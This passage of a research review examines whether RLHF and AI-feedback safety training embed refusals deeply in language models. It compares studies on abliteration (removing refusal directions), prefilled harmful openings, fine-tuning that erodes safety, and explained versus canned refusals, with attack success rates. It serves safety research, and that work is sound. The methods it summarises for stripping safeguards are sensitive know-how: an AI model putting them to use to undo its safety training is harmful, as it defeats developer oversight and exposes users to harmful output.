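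$$\text{gain}\approx a\,\delta,\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\approx b\,\delta^{2}\quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{gain}\approx\frac{a}{\sqrt{b}}\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

Both approximations hold only for small changes. Since the chatbots followed the rule, Bai and colleagues inferred that most of RLHF stays in this small-change region. They also noticed a similar curve in earlier research on summaries, where researchers had a model write N answers and kept the best few. Because choosing among a model's answers teaches it nothing, they wondered whether RLHF teaches new skills or just concentrates the model on some of its existing behaviours, a question they called "subtle, perhaps ill-defined".

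The 2024 finding that a pretrained model can finish a refusal once someone starts it fits the second possibility rather well, but it is far from enough to show how deeply refusals are embedded. Bai and colleagues calculated only one total for the divergence, and a total of 20 could mean 4 units on each of the first five tokens or 0.1 on each of 200. They also measured it on the chatbot's own answers. A chatbot that has learned to refuse seldom writes a harmful opening, so the total measures almost nothing about what would follow one, which is why Qi and colleagues used harmful answers instead.

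"Existing behaviour" also becomes a rather uninformative description at such large divergences. Keeping the best of N answers corresponds to a divergence of about log N, so reaching a divergence of 20 by selection alone would mean choosing one answer from about 485 million. The April chatbots typically stayed below 100, which leaves room for far rarer answers. Even if RLHF only selects, a selected habit could be easy or hard to remove. The square-root relation doesn't show which, because it comes from runs in which nobody tried to remove one.

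### Is an explained refusal deeper than a canned one?

Anthropic's researchers preferred explained refusals because they are more useful to the person asking. In theory, they might also be harder to remove. A model can give the same canned refusal to every harmful request, but to explain a refusal it has to identify what is wrong with that particular request. Training on explanations should therefore connect refusals to the model's knowledge of the subject, over many more tokens, and a connection that involves more of the model should be harder to remove.

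The best evidence for this comes from Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*. They trained three small chatbots on 4,289 long refusals written by GPT-4o, mixed with 5,711 ordinary examples. Each GPT-4o response began with a neutral overview of the topic, followed by the refusal itself and an ethical reason for it. They removed the most important refusal direction from both the original and the retrained version of each chatbot.

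| Chatbot | Refusals after removal, original version | Refusals after removal, trained on long refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 20.7% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.1% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% |

The differences are very large, and incoherent text doesn't explain them, since at least 89% of the trained chatbots' answers were coherent. But the chatbots in the right-hand column were also trained on thousands of additional refusals. Abu Shairah and colleagues did not train a version on the same number of short refusals, so the protection could come from the explanations, the extra training or the unusual order.

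Whether an explanation comes before or after the decision to refuse may matter a good deal. Llama-2-7B-Chat already gave long explanations before anyone retrained it. Its published refusal to describe a house break-in runs to 325 tokens and mentions its ethics, yet its safety training turned out to mainly affect the first few tokens. After "I cannot fulfill your request", a pretrained model can supply the rest, so safety training has little left to change. This doesn't apply to an explanation that comes before the decision, because there is no refusal yet for the model to continue.

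Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, tested reasons that come first. They fine-tuned three pretrained models on the same safety prompts with and without written reasoning before the decision, and trained a third version of each on pairs of better and worse answers. In two of the three models, reasoning made the refusal signal build up gradually across the layers instead of peaking in the middle. It also cut the success of one set of attacks, from 34.3% to 6.7% on Llama 3.1 8B. On a second set it barely helped (47.8% to 45.3%), whereas training on pairs brought the rate down to 21.8%. The version with the more evenly spread signal was not the hardest to attack. (Training on pairs also used more safety examples, so part of its advantage may come from that.)

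*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison of canned and explained refusals. Kim and Kim split each of 256 refusals into its stock statement and its reason, then trained otherwise identical models on the statements, the reasons, or both.

| Training refusals contained | Success of attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | Success of attacks, Mistral 7B | Safe *XSTest* questions answered, Llama | Safe *XSTest* questions answered, Mistral |
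|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock statement only | 25% | 27% | 48% | 56% |
| Reason only | 20% | 15% | 71% | 75% |
| Both, statement first | 21% | 16% | 39% | 49% |

Including reasons in refusals made the models somewhat harder to attack, and adding the stock refusal statement to those reasons mostly increased over-refusal. This supports Anthropic's preference for refusals that include reasons, but it doesn't test how deeply refusals are embedded, because the attacks didn't alter the models.

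In the constitution experiment, Khursheed and colleagues also compared rules stated with and without reasons. After the opposing training, the models' rates of harmful answers overlapped. The reasons supported the rules rather than individual refusals, and the most substantial one derived everything, including the rule against harm, from America's interests. A more relevant reason might have better withstood the opposing training.

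Explanations could plausibly spread refusals more widely inside a model, but the evidence doesn't show that they help refusals persist through further training. Kim and Kim's models would be good for testing both ideas. Someone could fine-tune all three versions on the same few hundred harmless examples, start their answers with harmful words and remove their main refusal directions, then see which still refused.

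### Does more AI-written safety data make refusals deeper?

AI feedback makes safety data easier to produce, and a developer might hope that enough of it would make refusals permanent. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) summarises a theoretical argument for this, which treats a model as a compressed version of its training data. On this view, further fine-tuning undermines alignment in inverse proportion to the size of the dataset. Safety datasets are tiny next to pretraining data, so their effects should be lost first, and those of a much larger safety dataset should last longer.

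*Safety Pretraining* (2025) reports the most encouraging result. It added safety material to pretraining and later fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems. Their attack success rate rose only marginally, while it rose much more in models that had safety training only at the instruction stage. But the safety material also came earlier and in a different form, so its amount may not explain the difference.

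*Open Character Training* (2025), which uses a form of Constitutional AI to teach personality traits, has a similar ambiguity. The researchers had the original model give the first answer in a conversation and the trained model continue from there. Models that had also trained on their own written reflections took up the intended character more reliably than models without that stage. The stage added both more AI-written data and a new kind of it, so either could have caused the improvement.

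Other results suggest that the kind of data matters more than the amount. Qi and colleagues used only 256 examples to make Llama-2-7B-Chat much more likely to refuse even after a harmful answer had begun. Each example, written entirely by models, started with part of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. When given 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the retrained model continued with harmful content 4.5% of the time, down from 57.0%. Its refusals also held up better under later fine-tuning on harmless data, though fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo them. People rarely write such disjointed text, so being able to generate it is an advantage of synthetic data that doesn't depend on volume.

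Adding more ordinary refusals had less effect in 2023. When Qi and colleagues mixed safety examples into the Alpaca data for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate of harmful responses fell from 31.8% to 21.8% with 250 examples, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000. With 330 test requests, the last three figures are indistinguishable. If each training step mainly changes the opening tokens, the benefit of more steps of the same kind should level off like this.

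Constitutional AI can't separate the effect of the amount of training data from the effect of its kind, because it never varied the number of AI labels. Its data would allow a test that separates them. Each of its 182,831 provocative prompts came with a draft answer, often a harmful one, and a revision. Qi and colleagues later built 256 examples with the same pairing. With the discarded drafts, one could train copies of the same model on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, with and without the harmful opening, and then fine-tune every copy on the same harmless data.

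### Human labels against AI labels

No published study appears to have compared human-labelled and AI-labelled safety training on any of the three measures of depth. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), compares the two sources of feedback on task performance and harmlessness. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) comes closer. It fine-tuned models on general data written either by people or by other models, then had an AI judge rate their answers to harmful questions. It confirmed that fine-tuning weakens safety, but it varied the source of the fine-tuning data, not the source of the earlier safety training.

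The evidence on each side comes from different models. Qi and colleagues worked with chatbots trained largely on human feedback, while Khursheed and colleagues worked with one trained to follow a constitution using an AI judge. Both kinds of model lost refusals quickly, but under very different pressures. Google's two harmlessness chatbots of 2023 would have allowed a direct comparison, which would have required a few hundred ordinary training examples and one more round of rating.
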